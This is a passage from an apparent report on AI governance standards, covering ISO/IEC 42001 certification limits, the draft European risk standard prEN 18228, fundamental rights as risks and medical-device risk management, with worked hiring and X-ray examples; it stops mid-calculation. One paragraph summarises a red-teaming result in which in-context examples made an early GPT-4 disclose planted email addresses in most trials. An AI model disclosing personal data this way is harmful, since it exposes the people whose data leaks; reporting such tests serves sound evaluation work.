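ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, deals with impact assessment. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), an organisation uses ISO/IEC 42001 to govern all its AI activities and ISO/IEC 42005 to assess how one system affects people, society and the environment. An annex to ISO/IEC 42005 provides an example template with headings for the system's purpose and its intended and unintended uses, the data, the algorithm and model, the place and conditions of use, the people affected, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures to deal with them.

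For the hiring tool, the heading on affected people is probably the most useful. A team that has to list them will start with recruiters and applicants, and may then think of different kinds of applicants. The heading on conditions of use would prompt the company to compare the supermarket group's applicants with those in its training data. But a template can't ensure that a team thinks carefully, and a team in a hurry could just write "job applicants" under affected people.

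The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing. Part 2, a technical specification published in 2025, gives an overview of how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI. SC 42 was still working on other parts that year, including one on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides ways of checking an AI system into controls, such as documentation and procedures, and tests, which measure how the system behaves. (It uses "control" more narrowly than ISO/IEC 42001 does.) The two complement each other, so a testing standard is needed. An auditor can confirm from the files that the software company made somebody responsible for monitoring the hiring tool, but only a test can show that the tool now treats career gaps fairly.

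Test results can depend heavily on which test an organisation chooses. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with published results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers put email addresses into the text given to the model and then tried to make the model disclose them. With a plain request, it disclosed none. When the text also contained one example of a model giving away such information, it disclosed them in 51% of trials, and with three examples in 84%. An organisation could file any of these three results under "tested for leaks of personal data". Similarly, the hiring tool might pass a test with six-month career gaps and fail one with four-year gaps. ISO/IEC 42001's guidance recommends test data that represent the intended use, but leaves the choice of data to the organisation.

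Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for a company that audits AI systems, argue that ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act both assume that assessors can break down words such as "fairness" into things they can measure, but give limited guidance on how to do it. Their argument seems right for the hiring tool, which was nearly fair on one measure and badly unfair on another.

ISO/IEC 12792, also published in 2025, is a taxonomy of transparency information. It gives common names to the kinds of information that people may need about an AI system, from the setting in which it operates to its model and datasets. A buyer could use these names in a contract. For example, the supermarket group might require information on where the 60,000 applications came from and which groups they under-represent, and a rival supplier's answers would then be easier to compare. The taxonomy does not specify how much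 a supplier has to disclose, so the buyer still needs to negotiate that.

### What a certificate covers

Certification is voluntary. KPMG (2025), which sells certification, describes a first audit of the documents and a second of how the organisation puts them into practice, followed by two surveillance audits. According to Dhiman, the surveillance audits are yearly and a certificate typically lasts three years. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the certifiers (ISO, 2025).

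A certificate means the auditors found that, within a stated scope, the organisation had an AI management system that met the requirements and was following it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate attests to a documented and audited process, not that any system is safe, lawful or fair. One reason is that ISO/IEC 42001, like ISO/IEC 23894, sets no maximum level of risk. A company with a limit of 5% for the hiring tool could hold the same certificate as one with a limit of 2%, although an auditor might question the higher limit, especially if the law forbids the result.

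The scope of a certificate also needs checking, because each organisation sets the boundaries of its own management system. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certification in November 2024, it named four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A surveillance audit a year later had no findings. This is useful information about the management of those four services, but not about the rest of Amazon's AI. The software company could likewise get and advertise a certificate that covers its customer-service chatbot but not the hiring tool.

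Companies sometimes claim more than this. In an announcement carried by MarTech Series, the advertising-measurement company IAS tells customers that its expanded certification further demonstrates that its use of AI is "safe, responsible and transparent". The auditors may well have found good processes for pursuing those aims, but a management system audit does not establish whether the AI is in fact safe.

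An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show compliance with the EU AI Act. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard rather than a technical specification for individual systems, whereas the Act regulates particular systems and their uses. Europe has a separate quality management standard for the Act, EN 18286. In the US, Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence in court, as Dhiman recounts, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

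### How many organisations have one

There is no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO surveys certificates for its management system standards every year, but GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 16 standards in the 2024 edition, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. The figures for two older standards, 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, give an idea of how large such a market can become.

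Even for the standards it includes, the survey counts only certificates from accredited certifiers, whose competence a national accreditation body has checked, according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021). Companies can also buy certificates from unaccredited certifiers, so a future figure for ISO/IEC 42001 would miss some certificates, probably the least reliable ones.

The limited evidence on ISO/IEC 42001 certification comes mostly from announcements. By November 2025, the British certifier BSI had won accreditation for the standard from the UK and Dutch accreditation bodies and was calling the certification market "crowded". It added US accreditation in March 2026. BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026) reports that the Saudi standards organisation, a public body, holds a certificate. Firms that advise others are also certified.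 KPMG Canada (2026) announced its certificate in August and said it could share the experience with clients who face the same questions. Such announcements show interest among large organisations with money for audits, but they can't show what share of AI developers has a certificate.

Research on the effects is just as limited. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, which reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations implemented the standard. These gains mainly benefit the organisations themselves. A study could settle what effect the standard has by comparing error rates or complaints at certified and uncertified companies with similar AI systems, preferably starting before the first audit.

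### Do management systems make AI safer?

The argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that many failures come from tasks that nobody was responsible for, or that people did once and never repeated. An engineer who cares about fairness might test a hiring tool before launch, but she may leave, and the applicants will change. Under the standard, managers have to assign the work, make sure it is repeated at planned intervals and audited, and receive the results. Somebody also has to approve the remaining risk, which makes it harder to ignore.

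An accident in October 2023 gives this argument some support. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi stopped, but then pulled over, as it was programmed to do, with the pedestrian still underneath. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, note that investigators found faults in the taxi's perception and control, and also in how Cruise communicated and reported the incident. No test of the driving software would have found the reporting problem, but requirements on communication and management review are aimed at such problems.

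One criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that a company can produce excellent paperwork for a bad product. Surve and colleagues turned clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions and applied them to a fictional robot company, Meridian. They gave it good emergency stops but no monitoring of how its AI models performed in use, and its management system left out the network that carried stop messages to the robots. Meridian still conformed on 143 of the 159 questions (89.9%). Only 49 of those 143 answers (34.3%) also reached what they call high assurance, which requires good evidence of monitoring, improvement and coordination between parts of the system. Other reasonable cut-offs for high assurance put that share between 22.4% and 46.2%.

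Meridian is an invented company, so these percentages don't show how common the problem is in real ones. It would also have trouble getting a certificate, because seven of its failures were major. I find the distribution of the questions more informative, since 127 of the 159 concerned the management system as a whole and only 32 concerned a particular part of the robots or their supervision. A company can therefore have a high pass rate while most of the technical questions remain open.

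Grades in an audit report can also hide what needs fixing. When Surve and colleagues applied the same questions to the public record of the Cruise accident, they graded both the company's poor disclosure and the taxi's behaviour after the collision as major failures, although managers would have to fix the disclosure and engineers the taxi's behaviour.

A certificate gives the supermarket group reason to expect that the software company has records, and the group should ask to see them. The most useful records would be the certificate's scope, the statement of applicability, the limit for wrongly rejected applicants and the latest test results for people with career gaps. A supplier with a working management system should be able to produce all of these quickly.

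## prEN 18228, the European draft for high-risk systems

ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose how it understands risk. The AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that filter job applications, to manage risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 9 of the Act briefly sets out what this involves, and CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18228 to turn it into detailed requirements.

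### What Article 9 requires

The provider must set up a risk management system, document it and maintain it throughout the life of the AI system. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* includes the 2026 amendments, which did not change this article.

The software company would first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of its hiring tool in normal use. It would then estimate and evaluate those risks, along with the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Once customers use the tool, the company would look for further risks in the data from that use. It must also adopt measures against the risks it has found. Paragraph 2 ties these measures only to risks in normal use, so a provider could argue that it need do nothing about misuse. That argument is hard to sustain because paragraph 5 covers all the risks that the provider has identified and evaluated.

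Paragraph 3 limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. For example, if a manager at the supermarket group interviews only her friends, the software company cannot prevent the harm to other applicants through design.

The central requirement, in paragraph 5, is that the residual risk after all measures must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The provider must choose measures in much the same order as in Guide 51, starting with design as far as is technically feasible and ending with information and, where appropriate, training for deployers. It must also test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

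Article 9 doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who judges it. The European Commission left the detail to the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires a standard that covers every element of Article 9 and treats risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Where applicable, the standard must include objectively verifiable criteria and methods for checking compliance. CEN and CENELEC may build on international standards only if these fit the Act's purpose and definitions. ISO/IEC 23894 would have been a poor fit because it defines risk in organisational terms.

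### The public part of the draft

The May 2026 draft of *AI Risk Management* is 71 pages long, and DIN, the German standards body, sells it from €173.40. The free preview contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions, stopping partway through a note on the meaning of "acceptable risk". It shows only the headings of the requirements, in clauses 4 to 12, and of the six annexes. Without a paid copy, a reader has to infer their likely content from those headings, the definitions and the Act.

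Annex ZA of the draft will state officially which clause covers which part of Article 9. The headings suggest the following match.

| Article 9 | What the provider must do | Headings in prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | Set up and document the system | 4.1 Process, 4.5 Plan, 4.6 File |
| Paragraph 2(a) | Identify and analyse risks | 6.2 Risk identification |
| Paragraph 2(b) | Estimate and evaluate risks, including those from misuse | 6.3 Risk estimation, 7 Risk evaluation |
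| Paragraph 2(c) | Evaluate further risks that market data reveal | 12 Pre-market and post-market activities |
| Paragraph 5 | Reduce risks in a fixed order until they are acceptable | 4.4 Risk acceptability criteria, 9 Risk control, 10 Overall residual risk |
| Paragraphs 6 to 8 | Test against thresholds fixed in advance | 8 Testing |

The scope has narrowed. In February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described a draft about effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large", and mentioned that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The May text covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly excludes the management of risks that organisations face. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only if it can in turn affect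 people's health, safety or rights. The software company's insurance against discrimination claims is therefore outside the process. A one-page annex deals with ISO 31000, presumably to explain the difference.

The draft also depends on another unfinished document, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. This is the draft's only binding reference, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists it as entering its own enquiry in late May. The Commission's request doesn't allow a standard to be presented as covering legal requirements that it leaves to another standard.

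### Managers, competence and acceptability criteria

Clause 4 starts with requirements for the organisation, followed by those for the AI system. Top management, meaning the people who direct the provider at the highest level, must put the risk management process in place and review it. The provider must also have a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk. An engineer at the software company could propose a limit for wrongful rejections, but under such a policy her directors would be accountable for how the company chose it.

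A separate subclause covers staff competence. Managing the hiring tool's risks requires at least some knowledge of machine learning, recruitment and equality law, and few people have all three. The Commission required CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights while writing the standard. It is not publicly known whether the draft requires providers to do the same.

The scope of *AI Risk Management* requires the provider to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It sets out one process for the criteria on individual residual risks and another for the criteria on overall residual risk. The acceptability criteria take up about four pages, more than risk evaluation and overall residual risk combined.

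An objective criterion in this sense is probably one that two people would apply the same way. "Wrongful rejections should be rare" fails that test, while "no more than 2%" and "no more than 20%" both pass. The one-page Annex D covers objective evidence for establishing the criteria. The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. The company could collect data on how often human recruiters make the same mistake, or on the limits that courts have applied. Such data help, but they can't by themselves determine how much unfairness people ought to accept.

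A note on "consultation" in the definitions recommends that providers seek the views of stakeholders, including affected people, when defining their criteria. A provider can also consult "proxies", meaning representatives such as charities, legal representatives or independent experts. For the hiring tool, a charity for older workers might argue for a much lower limit than the sales department would. The provider would still have to decide, but it would know what the people at risk think.

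### From the intended purpose to the hazardous situation

Risk analysis starts with the tool's intended purpose. The draft takes its definition of this term from the Act, and it covers the provider's promotional and sales material as well as the instructions. If the software company's brochure promises "the best candidates for any job", the supermarket group can reasonably use the tool to hire warehouse staff, and the company would have to assess that fully as normal use. A manual that limits the tool to head-office jobs would not help the company much if its sales team kept promising more.

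The next step is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which according to the notes may be intentional or unintentional. A busy recruiter might treat the score as a final decision. The definition also covers interaction with other AI systems, which is a concern in hiring. Many applicants now write their CVs with a chatbot, while the hiring tool may have been trained on CVs that people wrote themselves. Some applicants may also hide text in a CV to influence the score.

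The provider then identifies the system's risk-related characteristics, and after that its hazards, "risk scenarios" and hazardous situations. Guide 51 does not use the term "risk scenario", and the draft's definition is not public. The title of section B.2 places the term between the hazard and the hazardous situation, so it probably means the events that lead from one to the other. That meaning would fill a gap, because the draft's note on probability omits the "hazardous event" that appears in Guide 51's version.

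Suppose the hiring tool has a second problem besides career gaps. The employers who supplied the training data seldom interviewed people over 50, and the model has learned to mark down early graduation dates. The chain might look like this:

| Link | In the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model gives lower scores to CVs with early graduation dates |
| Risk scenario | A customer sets a cut-off and stops checking the CVs below it |
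| Hazardous situation | A 57-year-old applies for a job with that customer |
| Harm | She loses a place on the shortlist because of her age |

Writing down the scenario is useful because the provider may be able to interrupt it. For example, the software company could build the tool so that customers cannot switch off the check on low-scoring CVs.

Annex A gives five pages of examples of hazards and their consequences. Under an earlier proposal published by BSI, the standard would also have included checklists of AI-specific risk sources, harms and countermeasures. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a checklist for AI risk management as a separate technical report still under development. Until it appears, providers using the draft have the examples in Annex A and must identify any other hazards themselves.

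The company also has to consider vulnerable groups, which the draft defines broadly. They include people whose socio-economic circumstances, even temporary ones such as job loss, make them dependent on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood. By that definition, many of the tool's applicants belong to a vulnerable group whatever their age, and an unemployed 57-year-old belongs to one because of both age and unemployment.

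### Estimating the risk to older applicants

The software company tests the tool on 10,000 past applications, about as many as its customers receive in a year. Of these, 1,200 come from people over 50. Experienced recruiters have read every CV without seeing the score and decided who belonged on a shortlist. The tool wrongly rejects 5% of the younger applicants and 8% of the older ones:

- 8,800 × 0.05 = 440 younger applicants
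- 1,200 × 0.08 = 96 older applicants

The tool wrongly rejected 96 older applicants, 36 more than the 60 it would have wrongly rejected at the younger applicants' rate.

These numbers depend on several judgements. The recruiters decided which rejections were wrongful. If they undervalue older people in the same way as the employers in the training data, some wrongful rejections will look correct and the true figure will be higher than 36. The company also chose to compare older applicants with younger ones. That is sensible for measuring discrimination, but it treats 500 wrongful rejections (440 younger applicants and 60 older ones) as the baseline. Those applicants also lost a chance because of the tool's mistakes, and the company may need a second criterion for them.

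The draft defines severity as a "measure of the possible consequences of a hazard" and explicitly allows measures that aren't numbers. The company could grade a lost interview as "moderate", or as "serious" for someone with few other openings. It cannot know which applicants have few openings, so it has to decide whether to grade for the typical applicant or the worst affected.

Risk evaluation, in clause 7, compares the estimate with the acceptability criteria. Suppose the company finds a measure that lowers the wrongful rejection rate for older applicants from 8% to 6%, while the rate for younger applicants stays at 5%. The tool would then wrongly reject 72 older applicants, 12 more than if their rate were also 5%. Whether those 12 are acceptable depends as much on the form of the criterion as on how strict it is.

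| Criterion | At 8% | At 6% |
|---|---|---|
| No group has a rate above 7% | Fails | Passes |
| No group's rate is more than 1.25 times that of other applicants | Fails (1.6 times) | Passes (1.2 times) |
| No group's rate is more than half a percentage point higher | Fails (3 points) | Fails (1 point) |
| No more than 10 extra wrongful rejections per 10,000 applicants | Fails (36) | Fails (12) |

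All four criteria are objective, and a reasonable person could defend any of them, so a company that saw the results first could pick one that the tool passes. The directors should therefore approve the criterion, and somebody should date it, before the engineers run the test. It is much easier for an auditor to check the date than to judge whether the criterion was well chosen.

### Testing

Clause 8 covers testing in general, the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The test plan is a written document kept in the risk management file. Article 9 requires metrics and probabilistic thresholds to be set in advance. The hiring figures show why it matters that the thresholds are probabilistic.

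A rate of 6% in a sample of 1,200 people is only an estimate. If one treats the applications as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between older and younger applicants is

1.0 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 8,800) ≈ 1.0 ± 1.4 percentage points.

The true gap could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to 2.4 points, or up to 29 extra wrongful rejections among 1,200 people. If the threshold required the whole interval to lie below 2 points, the tool would fail, although its measured gap is only 1 point. With the same rates and the same number of younger applicants, the company would need about 2,700 older applicants in its test to pass. For smaller groups, such as people with a particular disability, it may never find enough CVs and would have to rely on other evidence. For example, it could change the graduation date on otherwise identical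 CVs and see whether the score changes.

Real-world testing means temporarily testing the system in the setting where people will use it. The supermarket group might run the tool alongside its recruiters for a month, without letting the scores affect any decision. The draft calls participants "subjects" and notes that the test can require their informed consent, which includes knowing about the hazards and risks of taking part. This language comes from clinical trials and is slightly awkward here, because a jobseeker may not feel free to refuse.

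### Controls and the risk that remains

Clause 9 contains a hierarchy of risk control. Its wording is not public, but it has to support the order in Article 9. For the hiring tool, the company would first look for a way to change the design, such as removing graduation dates and retraining the model on a larger set of older applicants. It would then have recruiters check low-scoring CVs, and after that give customers a warning and training. Other subclauses require the provider to verify that each measure is in place and works, evaluate the residual risk, and check that it has dealt with everything it identified.

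If retraining achieves the 6%, the tool will wrongly reject 24 fewer older applicants, but a shortlist has a limited number of places. Nobody has a complaint if the 24 replace weaker candidates, but if they replace equally good younger ones, the company has moved the harm from one group to another, and its assumption that the younger rate stays at 5% was wrong. The test after retraining should therefore cover applicants of all ages.

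It is harder to decide when a provider can stop reducing a risk. Suppose 6% satisfies the company's criterion, but its engineers believe they could lower the rate to 5.2% with another three months of work. Under the acceptability test in paragraph 5, the company can stop at 6%. But the same paragraph also requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and the extra work is clearly feasible. Taken literally, this second rule would require the company to keep improving the tool for as long as any improvement was possible, whatever the cost.

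*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* addressed this problem while the law was still under negotiation. It called the Commission's original approach to acceptability unworkable and supported amendments that would consider reasonableness and weigh costs against benefits, along with more stakeholder involvement and more guidance from regulators. The final Article 9 limits the duty to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and it mentions an appropriate balance between measures, but it doesn't mention cost. It seems reasonable to ask a company with many customers for three months' work to spare about ten people a year from wrongful rejection, and perhaps less reasonable to ask the same of a start-up with one customer. A provider that stops at 6% should at least record why.

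Clause 10 concerns the overall residual risk, which is the risk that remains from all hazards combined. Suppose the company's limit was 15 extra wrongful rejections per 10,000 applicants for any one hazard. After its measures, the tool causes 12 because of age, 9 because of career gaps and 14 because of foreign qualifications. Each figure is within the limit, but if no applicant is counted twice, the total is 35, almost as many as the 36 that the company refused to accept from age alone. A separate criterion for the total would let the company detect that the combined risk is too high.

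Adding up the figures can also hide how the risks are distributed. A 57-year-old woman with a foreign degree and four years out of work faces all three hazards, and her chance of a wrongful rejection may be far higher than that of any single group. Article 9 requires a judgement on the overall residual risk but doesn't prescribe a method for combining the individual risks. The company should test combinations of characteristics where it has enough data.

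### The risk management file and the years after sale

The risk management file is the set of records and other documents that the process produces. The draft takes this definition from ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. For the hiring tool, the file should let an outsider trace the age problem from start to finish: the hazard, the scenario, the 8%, the criterion and its date, the retraining, the 6%, and the name of the person who accepted the 12. If the file contains only the final figure, a reader cannot tell whether the company set the limit before or after it saw the results.

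Clause 11 covers the risk management review, which follows the evaluation of overall residual risk. Clause 12 covers collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it, both before and after the tool goes on the market. The post-market stage runs from first supply to decommissioning and includes maintenance and modifications. The software company again depends on its customers for the ages of the people shortlisted. Customers may not record them, so it would be wise to settle this in the contract.

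The company also has to recognise serious incidents. The draft takes its definition from the Act, which covers infringements of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights as well as death and serious damage. Unlawful age discrimination through the tool could therefore be a serious incident even though nobody was hurt. The company would get no automatic warning and might first learn of the discrimination from a rejected applicant's lawyer.

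### Fundamental rights as risks

Product safety standards deal with injuries such as burns, shocks and crushed fingers. prEN 18228 applies their method to rights, which is its most disputed feature. The draft defines interference with a right as "impairment of the protection provided", and adds that an interference needs no material or immaterial detriment. Its example is a person who accesses somebody's personal information without consent, which interferes with the right to privacy even if nothing else happens and the victim never finds out.

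The company counted 36 extra people who lost a place on a shortlist. But the model marked down older applicants in general for their early graduation dates, including those who reached the shortlist anyway and those who would have missed it at any age. Each of them was arguably treated worse because of age. If that is an interference, the number of people harmed is closer to 1,200 than to 36.

The choice of count can change which remedy looks best. If the company had reached 6% by asking recruiters to reinstate 24 older applicants, it would have cut wrongful rejections as much as retraining did, but the model would still have marked down all the others. Only changing the model addresses the interference. Testing cannot settle whether a court would find discrimination in a lower score that did not affect the outcome, because that is a legal question.

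Severity raises a similar problem, because the draft measures it by the possible consequences of a hazard, and an interference with a right that causes no detriment seems to have none. A provider who took this literally would rate the severity as zero and leave the risk out of the file, however probable it was. To avoid that absurd result, the provider has to treat the interference itself as a consequence and grade it by factors such as the importance of the right, how deep the intrusion goes, how long it lasts and how many people it affects.

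#### Qualified and absolute rights

The draft distinguishes qualified rights, where the law permits interference under certain conditions, from absolute rights, which nobody may limit or infringe under any circumstances. It also has a category of "privately enforceable" rights, which private companies as well as states have an enhanced legal responsibility to protect. Some of these rights come from anti-discrimination law, so they matter to the software company.

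Equal treatment by age is a qualified right. EU equality law allows some differences in treatment if the employer has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. A court applying that test would ask why the difference exists and whether the employer could have achieved its aim with less harm, so the size of the risk is only part of the answer. If the software company could remove the remaining gap cheaply, the 12 extra rejections might be unlawful even though there are only 12. A fire service that sets a maximum age for front-line recruits excludes every older applicant, yet the law may allow it. Multiplying probability by severity would rank the fire service far above the hiring tool, which is the wrong order in this case.

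Absolute rights cause a more basic difficulty. If an AI system that helps officials assess asylum claims wrongly describes a person's home country as safe, officials may send her back to be tortured. Suppose this happens once in 10,000 cases. A product safety engineer might accept the system if unaided officials made such errors more often. But the right not to be tortured is absolute, so the benefit to the other 9,999 people cannot justify what happens to her. However, no provider can show that the probability is zero, and strictly requiring zero would also rule out decisions by unaided officials.

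Treating normal operation and accidents separately can ease the difficulty. Nobody may design or approve a system whose normal operation interferes with an absolute right, however useful the system is. If the interference would be accidental, the provider has to keep reducing its probability and may not justify stopping by arguing that the benefits to others outweigh the harm to the remaining victims. Estimating the probability is still useful for showing which measures work, but the estimate can't make the interference permissible.

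#### Annex C and the case for the method

Annex C seems intended to address these problems. It has five pages on fundamental rights, with sections on how their protection varies and on "establishing risk acceptability criteria for fundamental rights interferences". The definitions also refer to it for other sources of law on rights. A provider that sells in many countries needs this help because the scope of a right can differ between places and, according to the draft, change over time. The text of Annex C is not public. The annex is informative, so a provider may treat it as optional unless clause 4.4 makes some of it binding.

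The AI Act limited CEN and CENELEC's choice of approach by defining risk as a combination of probability and severity and applying that definition to fundamental rights. The Commission's request repeats the definition. The approach also has a practical defence, since a provider cannot investigate every conceivable interference equally and needs a way to decide which to tackle first. The definition, like Guide 51's, prescribes no formula, so a provider could give any grave interference priority however unlikely it was.

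Human rights organisations also assess risk by severity and likelihood. ETUC describes a guide to assessing an AI system's impact on fundamental rights before deployment, published in December 2025 by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide recommends structured deliberation on the severity and likelihood of negative impacts, involving people who may be affected, followed by measures, monitoring and public transparency. A report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, based on interviews with providers, deployers and experts in fields including employment, also presents a rights-based approach to AI as feasible. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* defends a proportional reading of the law, in which more severe risks trigger stricter controls.

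These arguments support using probability and severity to find interferences with rights, set priorities and monitor the results. They don't show that a low enough score makes an interference lawful. The guide makes the estimates part of a discussion with affected people and rights experts, whereas a provider could produce them alone. It would be safest for the software company to ask a lawyer first whether any remaining difference by age is permissible, and only then to ask whether it is small enough. Following a harmonised standard would give the company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act's requirements, but not with equality law, so it could still lose in court even if it met its own criterion and had complete documentation.

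Another objection concerns who makes these decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the standards bodies must make discretionary choices about the protection of rights as well as technical ones. When the same group questioned the Commission, the Commission replied that it was not responsible for the content that CEN and CENELEC produce and could only decide whether to endorse a finished standard (European Commission, 2025). prEN 18228 doesn't really resolve this, because it sets no acceptable levels of risk and so leaves the hardest choices to providers. A committee of standards experts may be poorly suited to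 decide how much discrimination is acceptable, but providers have a stronger interest in the answer because they sell the tool.

### The enquiry of 2026

On 7 May 2026, CEN submitted the draft to its enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and comment. The Finnish body, SFS (2026), took comments from 10 May to 9 July, and DIN ran its public consultation on the German and English text from 11 September to 11 November. No result was public by early December.

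Few details of the comments on the draft are public. The committee held an internal ballot on an earlier version in June 2025, and CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that that version drew a substantial number of comments. ETUC's group on AI standards submitted a consolidated set of comments aimed at making the standard reflect workers' needs.

A negative vote would delay the draft but would not necessarily end it. EN 18286, the related standard on quality management, failed its first enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but it was approved in June (CEN and CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*). On 19 October, the Commission announced that the standard had been cited in the Official Journal (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

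Under an exceptional procedure, CEN and CENELEC (2025) may skip the final formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive, and they then hold the comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18228, even a correct objection to its treatment of fundamental rights could have no effect on the first edition.

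## Safety standards for medical devices and road vehicles

prEN 18228 borrows much of its structure from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Makers of medical devices and cars had detailed safety standards long before they used machine learning, and both industries have extended those standards instead of starting again. ISO 14971 already covers any hazard to health, so device makers mainly needed help with finding the hazards that machine learning brings. Carmakers had a harder problem. Their main standard for electronics covers only faults, and a car with no fault at all can still fail to recognise a person in the road.

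### ISO 14971

ISO published the first edition of ISO 14971 in 2000 and confirmed the current one, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), in March 2025. This edition defines hazard, harm and risk as Guide 51 does. The sample text from ISO (2019) counts data as property, so the loss of a patient's scans can be a harm, and it excludes business risk from the standard's scope.

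*Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by van Vroonhoven, the convener of the group responsible for the standard, describes a six-step process. The manufacturer writes a plan that includes its criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the risks, reduces those that fail the criteria, judges the overall residual risk, and checks before sale that it has carried out the plan. In the sixth step, which continues for as long as people use the device, the manufacturer has to look actively for information about its own product and similar ones, and update the risk management file if it finds a new hazard.

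Like prEN 18228, ISO 14971 requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the acceptable levels. Unlike Article 9 of the AI Act, it formally takes benefits into account. The manufacturer judges the overall residual risk in relation to the benefits of using the device. If a single risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer may weigh it against the benefits only if reducing it further is not practicable. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.

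To estimate a risk, the manufacturer may split the probability of harm into two factors:

P = P1 × P2,

where P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. The split is optional, but it suits machine learning well. Tests of a model help to estimate P1, whereas P2 often depends on the people who work with it.

### The guide to machine learning

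In 2023, BSI and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, published a guide to applying this process to machine learning. The American edition is AAMI TIR34971 and the British one is BS/AAMI 34971. The guide does not change the process or add requirements. According to AAMI (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration had recognised a 2022 predecessor as suitable for meeting legal requirements for medical devices.

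BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) explains that device makers needed more help because they often identify risks from clinical knowledge and experience with similar devices, and there may be little such experience for machine learning. The guide gives an example of a program that learned an unintended pattern. The program was meant to tell wolves from huskies, but it learned to rely on the snow in the background of many of the wolf photographs.

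BSI's *Consultation on new guidelines for the application of ISO 14971* lists the main themes as data quality and security, bias, over-trust and systems that keep learning. Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023), an article from a company that sells risk management software, gives more detail on each. Data can be wrong, incomplete, inconsistent between sources or influenced by someone's opinions. They can also differ in quality from the data the device will receive in use, for example when a company trains a model on sharp images from a research hospital and sells it to clinics with older scanners.

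The entries on bias include selection bias, confounding variables and proxy variables. A proxy variable stands in for another, as the graduation date on a CV does for age. Over-trust means relying on a device even when there are signs that it is wrong. It is more likely when users have a heavy workload or little confidence in their own judgement, as many junior doctors do on a night shift.

For a device that keeps learning, the guide suggests validating the model continuously and, where necessary, returning to an earlier validated version. Security overlaps with these safety concerns because tampering is hard to notice in an opaque model.

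### From hazard to control in an X-ray tool

Suppose a company makes software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and moves the suspicious ones to the front of the radiologists' queue. A hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, and 200 of them show an untreated collapsed lung.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain, a thin tube, into the chest. Many of the company's training images come from patients who already had one, and the model has learned to look partly for the drain. This is the hazard, and it works just like the snow behind the wolves. The company tests the tool on 500 X-rays that show a collapsed lung:

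| X-rays in the test | Number | Found by the tool | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 350 | 343 | 98% |
| Without a drain | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| All | 500 | 448 | 89.6% |

The overall result looks good, but the patients who most need the tool have no drain. At the hospital it would miss 30% of the 200, or 60 a year. The hazardous situation is that an untreated patient's X-ray waits at the back of the queue. If 5% of such patients get worse before a doctor notices, then P1 = 60 / 20,000 = 0.003 and

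P = 0.003 × 0.05 = 0.00015,

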